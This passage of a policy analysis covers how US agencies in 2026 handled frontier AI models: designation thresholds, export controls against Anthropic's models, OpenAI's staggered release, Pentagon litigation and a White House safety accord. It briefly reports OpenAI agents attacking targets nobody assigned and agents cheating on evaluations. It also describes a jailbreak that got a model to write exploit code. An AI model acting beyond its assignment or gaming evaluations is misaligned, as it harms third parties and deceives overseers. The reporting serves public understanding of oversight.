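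The undefined threshold also makes it impossible for a startup to plan its launch when it can't tell whether its model is covered. Suppose the benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, the best model solves 80 and the startup's new model solves 60. The startup's model is covered if "state-of-the-art" means solving at least 50 tasks, but not if it means scoring within ten tasks of the best model.

The choice of rule also affects safety. If the best model solves 95 tasks a year later, the ten-task rule would exempt a new model that solves 80, even though officials reviewed an equally capable model the year before. A fixed threshold would avoid this but would cover more companies every year, including some whose models added little to what the public already had.

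Computing power would be easier to measure. A pending bill sets a threshold of 10²⁶ operations during training, and developers can calculate in advance how many operations a model will need. De Mooy considers the threshold useful only as a first screen. Developers can stay just below it, build more capable models with the same amount of computing, or add dangerous skills afterward with a little more training.

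The most serious gap is that the NSA may look only for hacking ability. The order's benchmark measures cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking could fall below the threshold even if it could guide a person with little training through making a dangerous virus. Its developer would then have no reason to offer the 30 days of access. The framework's reference to "national security risks" may be broader, but a White House official described the tests to Reuters in August as measures of hacking ability (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). CAISI does look for biological and chemical dangers, but it cannot designate a model, and the order does not require the NSA director to consult it.

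The danger from a model that hacks depends on how often it attacks targets nobody assigned, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, as well as on its skill. A benchmark that scores models on assigned hacking tasks measures only the skill. CAISI has published research on a related problem, agents that cheat on evaluations, but the order does not make such behavior a ground for designation.

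## Restricting the export of chips and the release of models

In June 2026 BIS took two models off the market, which CAISI and the NSA cannot do. It used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the same law that lets it decide which Nvidia chips can go to China. The Act clearly covers chips, but BIS struggles to catch smugglers. The order on models was easy to enforce because Anthropic obeyed within hours, but it is doubtful that the Act covers what BIS ordered.

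### How export controls work

The Act authorizes the Commerce Secretary to list controlled items, list foreign persons and uses that threaten national security, and restrict exports, as the federal district court in Washington explained in *FedEx Corporation v. U.S. Department of Commerce* (2020). Each listed item has a classification number, which an exporter checks along with the destination to see whether it needs a license.

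BIS shares most license applications with the Defense, State and Energy departments, which have 30 days to object. Disagreements go up through a series of committees and can reach the president. For some items and countries, BIS announces in advance how it will treat applications. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses nearly every application, while under "case-by-case review" the exporter has a real chance of approval.

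BIS can also skip the list and send one company an "is informed" letter, as it did in April 2025 to require a license for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for chips and supplies it could no longer use.

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. For example, if an Indian engineer on a work visa reads controlled chip designs in a California office, the employer needs a license if sending the designs to India would require one. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

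A willful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The civil penalty is up to about $370,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS can impose it without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules. FedEx challenged this because it could not check the contents of every parcel it carried. It lost in the district court in 2020 and on appeal in 2022.

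Courts have little power to review these decisions. The Act exempts BIS from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually ask a judge to set aside an arbitrary agency decision. A company can still argue that BIS violated the Constitution or plainly exceeded its powers, but it will probably lose if it argues only that BIS relied on weak evidence. It can get a hearing before paying a civil penalty, but only if it first risks a violation.

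### Nvidia's chips and China

The government used to block chip sales only to the Chinese military. In 2015 it stopped Intel from selling advanced processors to military supercomputer centers, but shell companies kept buying them, according to CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*. In October 2022 BIS therefore restricted the most powerful AI chips for all buyers in China. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) thought the administration got the scope and timing right, despite some flaws.

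BIS measures a chip's processing power by multiplying the trillions of operations it can perform per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 4,992. The 2022 limit was 4,800, but it applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia reduced the A100's connection speed to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800.

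In October 2023 BIS dropped the condition about connection speed, so the A800 needed a license too. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only about 2,400 but whose fast memory makes it useful for running trained models.

| Date | Government action | Effect on Nvidia's sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS limits processing power combined with connection speed | A100 and H100 need a license; Nvidia sells the slower-connecting A800 and H800 |
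| October 2023 | BIS drops the connection-speed condition | A800 and H800 need a license; Nvidia sells the H20 |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts advanced memory and more chipmaking equipment, and lists 140 more companies | H20 sales continue |
| January 2025 | BIS issues the AI Diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system | Existing limits on China remain |
| April 2025 | BIS requires a license for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
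| May 2025 | Commerce announces that it will rescind the Diffusion rule | Existing limits on China remain |
| July–August 2025 | The administration agrees to license the H20, reportedly for 15 percent of the revenue | Beijing discourages purchases |
| December 2025–January 2026 | President Trump allows H200 sales and BIS writes the terms into a rule | H200 eligible for a license; newer Blackwell chips such as the B200 are not |

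CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* describes the December 2024 changes, which also covered foreign-made products containing American technology. The Diffusion rule would have gone further by controlling sales to most of the world. Twenty allied nations could have bought chips freely, while other countries would have faced limits meant to stop chips from reaching China through them (Axios' *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls aimed at China* (2025)).

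Under the January 2026 rule, BIS reviews applications to export a chip to China case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 is under both limits, with a score of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800. The exporter must show that American buyers will still have enough supply, have an independent laboratory in the United States test the chips, and confirm that the Chinese buyer screens its remote users. The exporter also cannot ship more than half as many of a chip to China as it has sold to American customers.

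The government also takes 25 percent of the chips' value. The Act forbids charging a fee for a license application and the Constitution forbids taxing exports, so the administration collects the money as an import tariff when the chips, made in Taiwan, enter the United States for testing.

The H200 has almost seven times the processing power of the H20, which the same administration had blocked nine months earlier. Such policy changes are lawful, because the Act leaves the choice largely to the president and the Commerce Secretary. But they make it hard for Nvidia to plan a product for China, and for BIS to persuade other governments that a particular limit is essential to security.

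### Who catches the smugglers

BIS decides on licenses and investigates violations, but the Justice Department prosecutes smugglers. On December 8, 2025, the department announced that it had broken up a network accused of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. President Trump announced the same day that he would allow H200 sales to China. His decision did not affect the charges, because exporting the chips without a license is a crime even if BIS might have granted one.

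In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro, which makes servers that use Nvidia chips. They allegedly helped a Southeast Asian company buy about $2.5 billion worth of servers, many of which went on to China, and set up dummy servers to fool inspectors.

The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. BIS had fewer than 600 employees in total and only about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. Congress raised the bureau's budget from about $191 million in fiscal 2025 to $235 million in fiscal 2026, although CEPA's *The US Goes All In on China Chip Controls* had predicted that it would refuse to expand it.

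More officers would help only if they knew where the chips were. Jimmy Goodrich, speaking in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, compared checking data centers without such a record to finding a needle in a haystack. He also said Chinese companies such as ByteDance use large clusters of chips outside China over the internet. In that case no chip enters China, so a customs check would find nothing. Rhodium Group's *All In* describes the October 2023 rules as a step toward regulating rented computing power. The House's remote-access bill would bring it under export controls.

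Congress can rewrite the controls, fund enforcement and question the companies. In 2025 the Senate's version of the annual defense bill would have required chip makers to serve American buyers before buyers in China, but negotiators removed the provision in December. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that Huang told a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, that he now believed computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled. Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls, and that a Justice Department official knew of no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company. Controlling the manufacturer alone does not stop smuggling, because the customers of Nvidia's customers can break the law even if Nvidia obeys it.

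### The order against Anthropic

A closed model is easier to control than a chip because it stays on servers that the developer or its cloud partners run. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share one underlying model. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems.

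Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, then found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to Reddie (2026) in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused.

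BIS's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It prohibited the company from giving foreign nationals anywhere access to either model without a license, and threatened civil and criminal penalties (Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*). Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

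Anthropic noted that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Sacks said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

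Anthropic considered the finding minor. It reported that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If this is correct, the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing new. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a stake in the result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. The government did not publish evidence that would let outsiders check its view.

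Hostility to Anthropic may also have been a motive, since the company was already in court with the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, and Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable hacking abilities. But two weeks later the government restricted OpenAI's next model by other means, so hostility to Anthropic is less likely to have been the only reason.

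### Why a rule about foreigners removed the models for everyone

Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees.

Many people also use a model through another company's software. Suppose an American firm has 200 programmers, 15 of them foreign nationals, and its coding tool sends all their requests to Anthropic through one account. Anthropic can see that the firm is American but not who typed each request. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that automated systems could cause the same problem by sending requests to a restricted model that no one had chosen to use. Since a company can owe civil penalties for violations it did not know about, Anthropic had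 good reason to switch off both models for everyone.

Officials may have expected this. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government also wanted to stop the release for Americans and used export controls because they were the tool available. It cites an official who told Axios that the model had to stay "locked down" until the government had strengthened its own security. That remark is hard to explain if officials were concerned only about foreign users.

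The shutdown affected people who had nothing to do with the jailbreak. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a small American company that makes software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models and had Canadian programmers. On June 23 it asked a federal court to set the order aside.

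### How the models came back

Four House members, two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick on June 18. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published, they asked what evidence the department had, whether other models had the same abilities, and who in the administration would decide when access could return. They asked for answers by June 26.

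On that date Lutnick allowed certain American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on July 1. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic reported that CAISI had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, its testers were less worried than the officials who ordered the shutdown.

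Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter set no criteria for reimposing them and did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

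No court ruled on the order. Legion dropped its suit after access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports. If Legion had continued, the government could have argued that there was nothing left to decide. The government made that argument in *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State* (2023), a Texas case about export controls on files for 3-D printed guns, after the State Department stopped regulating the files. Courts sometimes hear such cases anyway if the dispute is likely to recur but would end too quickly to be litigated, but an 18-day order can do most of its damage before a judge rules.

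### OpenAI's limited release

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, the Office of Science and Technology Policy and that of the National Cyber Director, asked OpenAI to offer the model only to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, spoke on June 24 to Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model.

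OpenAI opened the preview on June 26. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that the company sent customers' names to the government, which gave feedback. Quartz (2026) reported that about 20 partners had access at first, and that Altman told staff the government was approving access "customer by customer".

The official concern was again hacking. OpenAI reported in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that the strongest version had found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI planned further testing during the preview, so the delay may have had some safety value. But Altman made clear that OpenAI had intended to open the model to everyone that day, and the company wrote that such a process should not become the "long-term default".

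Mitchell reported on July 8 that a source had told Axios the day before that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The model became publicly available on July 9. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but did not describe them (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). The public therefore does not know whether OpenAI fixed a serious problem during the 13-day delay.

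### Whether this amounts to licensing

Lee (2026) argues in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that OpenAI's delay showed the government had adopted a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic. The Center for American Progress accepts that no single step creates a licensing system, but argues that the steps together do. The order against Anthropic gave OpenAI a strong reason to agree to the government's request.

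In response, the White House points to Executive Order 14409, which disclaims mandatory licensing. OpenAI also presented its limited release as a choice it made at the government's request. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, not because the administration had decided to regulate more heavily.

Officials' own wording undermines the denial. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, Lutnick wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, as quoted in Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). An approval that a company needs before it can sell its product is effectively a license. In June, Anthropic also needed a license by law, because BIS's letter expressly required one.

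The argument is weaker as a description of the whole industry. Anthropic released Fable 5 without needing permission and lost access three days later. OpenAI faced no stated penalty for refusing. Two cases in one month show that the government can get a delay from the leading developers, but not that every developer must wait for approval.

The arrangement is worse than a formal licensing system in one respect, because an applicant for a drug or aircraft license can read the requirements and appeal a refusal. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to win approval for a model as capable as Mythos. Without criteria, officials cannot easily prove that they treat competing developers alike, and a developer cannot tell whether they do.

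The division of responsibility made this worse. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that Commerce had only a consultative role in designing the tests under the June order, yet it took Anthropic's models off the market. Two White House offices made the request to OpenAI, and Lutnick then sought assurances of his own. A developer that satisfied one of these offices could not be sure it had satisfied the others.

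### Whether the law covered the models

Commerce relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in specified countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But its order covered every foreign national, so even a Canadian programmer needed a license. The Harvard Law Review essay on the order adds that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence use the models made possible.

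The department also cited its power to set interim controls on emerging technologies. The four House members read the Act as requiring an interagency and public notice process before Commerce identifies such a technology, and they asked whether the department had followed it.

The main difficulty with treating access to Fable 5 inside the United States as a deemed export is that a deemed export takes place only when someone releases technology or source code to a foreign person, and Fable 5's users received only its answers. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

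Commerce could reply that a model's answers can reveal a great deal. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. But this reply is weaker because the regulations exclude the version of ordinary software that runs on a computer from the deemed-export rule, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

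Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, under which a particular answer could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to develop a controlled cyberattack tool. That theory would support a ban on such answers. To justify cutting off all access, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not keep those answers from foreign users, which the two sides disputed.

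The order had a stronger legal basis for Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. The Diffusion rule of January 2025 had created a classification for the weights of the most advanced closed models. But Commerce announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, and Reddie notes that BIS does not enforce the classification. Even the Diffusion rule might not have covered a customer who only asked the model questions.

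Treasury's sanctions powers would not have been an easy substitute. They extend to some cloud services, but Congress has barred their use against "informational materials", and an AI model's answers may qualify.

These arguments might have persuaded a court that Commerce's reading was wrong, but that may not have been enough for Anthropic to win. Because the Act allows only narrow court review, the company would probably have had to show that BIS had plainly exceeded its powers, and BIS could have answered that the law on model access was unsettled. Anthropic's best reply might have been the major questions doctrine, which requires agencies to have clear authorization from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Export control officials have broad authority over foreign trade, but Congress never clearly gave them control over which AI models Americans can use.

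### First Amendment objections

A developer could also argue that blocking a model restricts speech. The closest case concerns Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who needed a government license to publish encryption software. In the 1990s a district court and then an appeals court panel sided with him, holding that source code could be protected speech. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision, so the case is not binding precedent.

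Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. People write algorithms partly for other people to read, whereas weights are numbers that control what a computer does. They also think the First Amendment probably protects what people create with a model. A ban on access could therefore burden users' speech even if the weights had no protection. For example, a journalist who used Fable 5 to analyze documents lost a tool for speaking, although other models remained available.

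The government could respond that it was restricting a dangerous function, not opinions, and courts are more tolerant of such rules. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that would ban TikTok unless its Chinese parent company sold it, partly because the law's purpose was to protect national security rather than to control the content of videos. A restriction on helping users break into computers would therefore be easier to defend than a demand that a model change its political answers. The Center for American Progress fears that officials could secretly make such a demand as a condition of release, but it offers no evidence that this has happened.

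Courts are also especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens. For the strictest kind, such as a ban on publishing research, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat an approval process for models more leniently if it has proper safeguards. The Supreme Court set out such safeguards in a 1965 film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly, any restraint before a court ruling had to be brief, and the government had to go to court and justify the ban.

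BIS's order to Anthropic had none of these safeguards. It set no end date, the company received no written evidence, and the government did not have to justify the order to a judge. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any system for licensing them. This seems sensible, since the protections would help a developer contest a mistaken order even if courts later decided that weights are not speech.

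### What an official would need to stop a release lawfully

An official who wanted to stop a dangerous release would need a statute that covers the release itself, whoever the users are. Senate negotiators were discussing such a statute in September. Without one, officials have to treat the release as an export, as BIS did with Fable 5.

The statute would also have to define the danger. It could reasonably start by comparing a model with what is already available, because withdrawing one model achieves little if attackers can get the same help from another. After the June dispute, Anthropic proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Developers should not write the tests that officials apply to them, but these criteria are specific enough for a judge to examine.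 If Anthropic's comparison was accurate, the Amazon jailbreak would have scored low on added ability.

The official would need to act within hours, which rules out a full hearing beforehand. Federal judges can already issue a temporary restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires within 14 days. A law on model releases could let a named official issue a similar order, but require the official to give the developer written reasons within a few days and the government to persuade a judge before the order could continue. The judge could review classified evidence in private.

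Under that procedure, the order against Anthropic would have expired on June 26 unless the government had proved its case. That is only four days before Commerce lifted the controls. But a judge would have considered whether older models could do the same things, and Anthropic would not have had to negotiate with the department that imposed the order.

Such a law would not deal with informal pressure unless it also covered requests. If officials asked OpenAI to wait and it agreed, as it did with GPT-5.6, a court would have no order to review. Congress could require officials to put these requests in writing, with a reason and an end date. OpenAI would then know how long the government wanted it to wait and what would happen if it refused.

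## Setting conditions through federal contracts and voluntary commitments

The government can also bind a company without ordering it to do anything, either by writing a condition into a contract that the company accepts to get the business or by persuading the company to make a public promise. In 2026 the Defense Department tried to change its terms for using Anthropic's models, and the White House obtained safety promises from six companies.

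### From preference to requirement

Tillipman, a procurement law specialist, argues that federal purchasing could make the voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 compulsory for developers that want government business. A statute, executive branch procurement rules, or the terms of individual contracts could impose the requirement.

Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate federal and commercial versions. Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier models.

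The executive branch can set contract conditions without Congress. The president signs an order, the Office of Management and Budget turns it into instructions, and agencies add clauses to their contracts, sometimes before the formal purchasing regulations change. President Trump's 2025 order against "woke AI" followed this process. The Energy Department made compliance with the resulting principles "material" to winning a contract and receiving payment, and warned that it could terminate the contracts of companies that did not comply. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum directed defense and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's AI policies.

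An individual agency can encourage developers to complete the review without a general rule. It can reject bids from developers that skipped the review, or give higher scores to those that completed it. Suppose an agency scores bids out of 100 and reserves 10 points for completing the review. A developer that skipped it earns 82 of the other 90 points, and a competitor that completed it earns 75. The competitor wins by 85 to 82, even though the review was optional. After losing a few contracts this way, the first developer would probably volunteer for the review.

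Most purchasing officials cannot test a frontier model themselves, so they have good reason to rely on a central review. The government already uses central review for cloud services through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which gives agencies a common security baseline. FedRAMP began in 2011 as guidance from the Office of Management and Budget. It quickly became, in practice, a requirement for selling cloud services to the government, and Congress wrote it into law in 2022.

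Tillipman expects the review of frontier models to harden in the same way, but with a classified standard in place of FedRAMP's public one. Officials had not yet designed the review when she wrote in June, so she was forecasting from earlier programs. Suppliers can push back on such programs, as contractors did when they narrowed the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification and delayed it for years.

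### How requirements reach subcontractors

A developer can come under federal requirements without signing a federal contract. Suppose a software company uses one of OpenAI's models to process benefit claims for an agency, and its contract with the agency requires it to report AI security incidents within three days. The company cannot meet that deadline unless OpenAI tells it about incidents promptly, so it will ask OpenAI to promise this in their own agreement.

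Some clauses require contractors to pass their obligations on to suppliers. The Energy Department's clause on "unbiased AI", for example, applies to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, contractors have a strong incentive to pass their obligations on, because a contractor that falsely certifies compliance can be sued under the False Claims Act, which allows the government to recover three times its losses. Tillipman expects these obligations to include cooperation with audits and limits on training models with government data.

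This gives officials influence over companies they do not deal with directly, but that influence depends on the contractor's bargaining power. A small contractor may be unable to get new terms from OpenAI, and would then have to find another model or give up the federal work.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explained in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that these limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits. The Defense Department had given the company a top secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

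In the fall of 2025 the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats are hard to reconcile because the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

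Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. A day later Emil Michael, the official negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

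Hegseth relied on two statutes, which define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense authorization act for fiscal 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
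| Where the company can sue | Federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | Unlawful, August 27, 2026 | Lawful, September 25, 2026 |

### How two courts reached different results

Lin concluded that Section 3252 covers covert acts, such as hiding malicious code in a component, and not open insistence on a contract term. She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. He wrote the four-page memo one business day after Hegseth had announced the result. The statute also requires notices to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, and Hegseth's notices did not.

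Lin also found constitutional violations. Michael's memo cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason for the higher risk. Lin treated this as direct evidence of retaliation for speech. The government conceded that no statute authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with Anthropic. Lin granted a permanent injunction but left the department free to choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

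The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges considered the financial harm to one company less serious than having courts manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict. In September they upheld the designation by two votes to one.

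Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his reasoning that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had argued that it could not reach into a model already running on military systems. Katsas replied that the department would need new versions, and that Anthropic shapes each one through training.

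The courts could disagree about whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk because they applied different definitions. Katsas had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute. But the definitions do not explain why the courts also disagreed about the government's motive, given much the same events. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

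The two courts also treated the lack of advance notice differently. Lin saw no urgency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond. The D.C. Circuit accepted that the department had to move quickly. It considered any error under the 2018 law harmless because Anthropic received the supporting documents on March 19 and Hegseth rejected its objections on June 3. Neither court has to follow the other, because appeals from Lin's court go to a different circuit.

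*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reported that for now the department can keep removing Claude and can bar its use in defense work. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider boycott. A company that builds aircraft for the Air Force could therefore use Claude to plan its advertising, but not in its work for the department.

### Whether refusing a contract term is a security risk

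The government's best argument is about who should decide how the military fights. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit. The institute accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". The department also pointed to an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation abroad. Michael took this as a sign that the software might stop working when the military needed it. Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding. Before the designation, Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to that use.

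This is a good reason to change suppliers but a weaker one for calling Anthropic a security risk. In California the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Every developer shapes its next model through training, so the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply to OpenAI or Google. The department could then use the designation against whichever of them refused its terms. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, would have limited the law to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same designation.

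The majority responded to the claim that milder measures were available by saying that examining each contractor's use of Claude separately would have brought delay, cost and uncertainty. That is a fair concern for a department with thousands of contractors, although ordinary procurement rules already restrict subcontracts with companies that the government has suspended or barred.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its reading when Congress' own words point to a narrower set of threats. The request was still pending on November 20, when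 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings for the executive branch, a suggestive but small sample.

### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft was not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists four layers of oversight that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish:

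- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and keep models from accessing other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone involved and oversees repairs.

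The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The White House's AI task force is responsible for carrying out the accord. On December 3 the White House said the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of its subsidiary xAI, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. Starting early gives auditors time to learn a company's systems, but the first contracts may have to change in February, once the standards are out.

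### Who would notice a broken promise

Most of the checking falls to people whom the company employs, pays or appoints. An outside auditor is more independent than an internal team, but it may hesitate to criticize a client that can replace it. A federally supervised board inspects the financial auditors of listed companies, but no equivalent body inspects AI auditors. A board committee can also be weak when one shareholder can replace the directors, as Mark Zuckerberg can at Meta because he controls a majority of the shareholder votes.

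The task force could ask companies whether they have met the deadlines, but it has no known power to inspect their records or punish them. If OpenAI had not hired an auditor by January 1, the first consequence would probably be embarrassment. An agency could give the accord legal force by requiring companies that bid on its contracts to certify that they follow it, because a false certification could lead to a False Claims Act suit.

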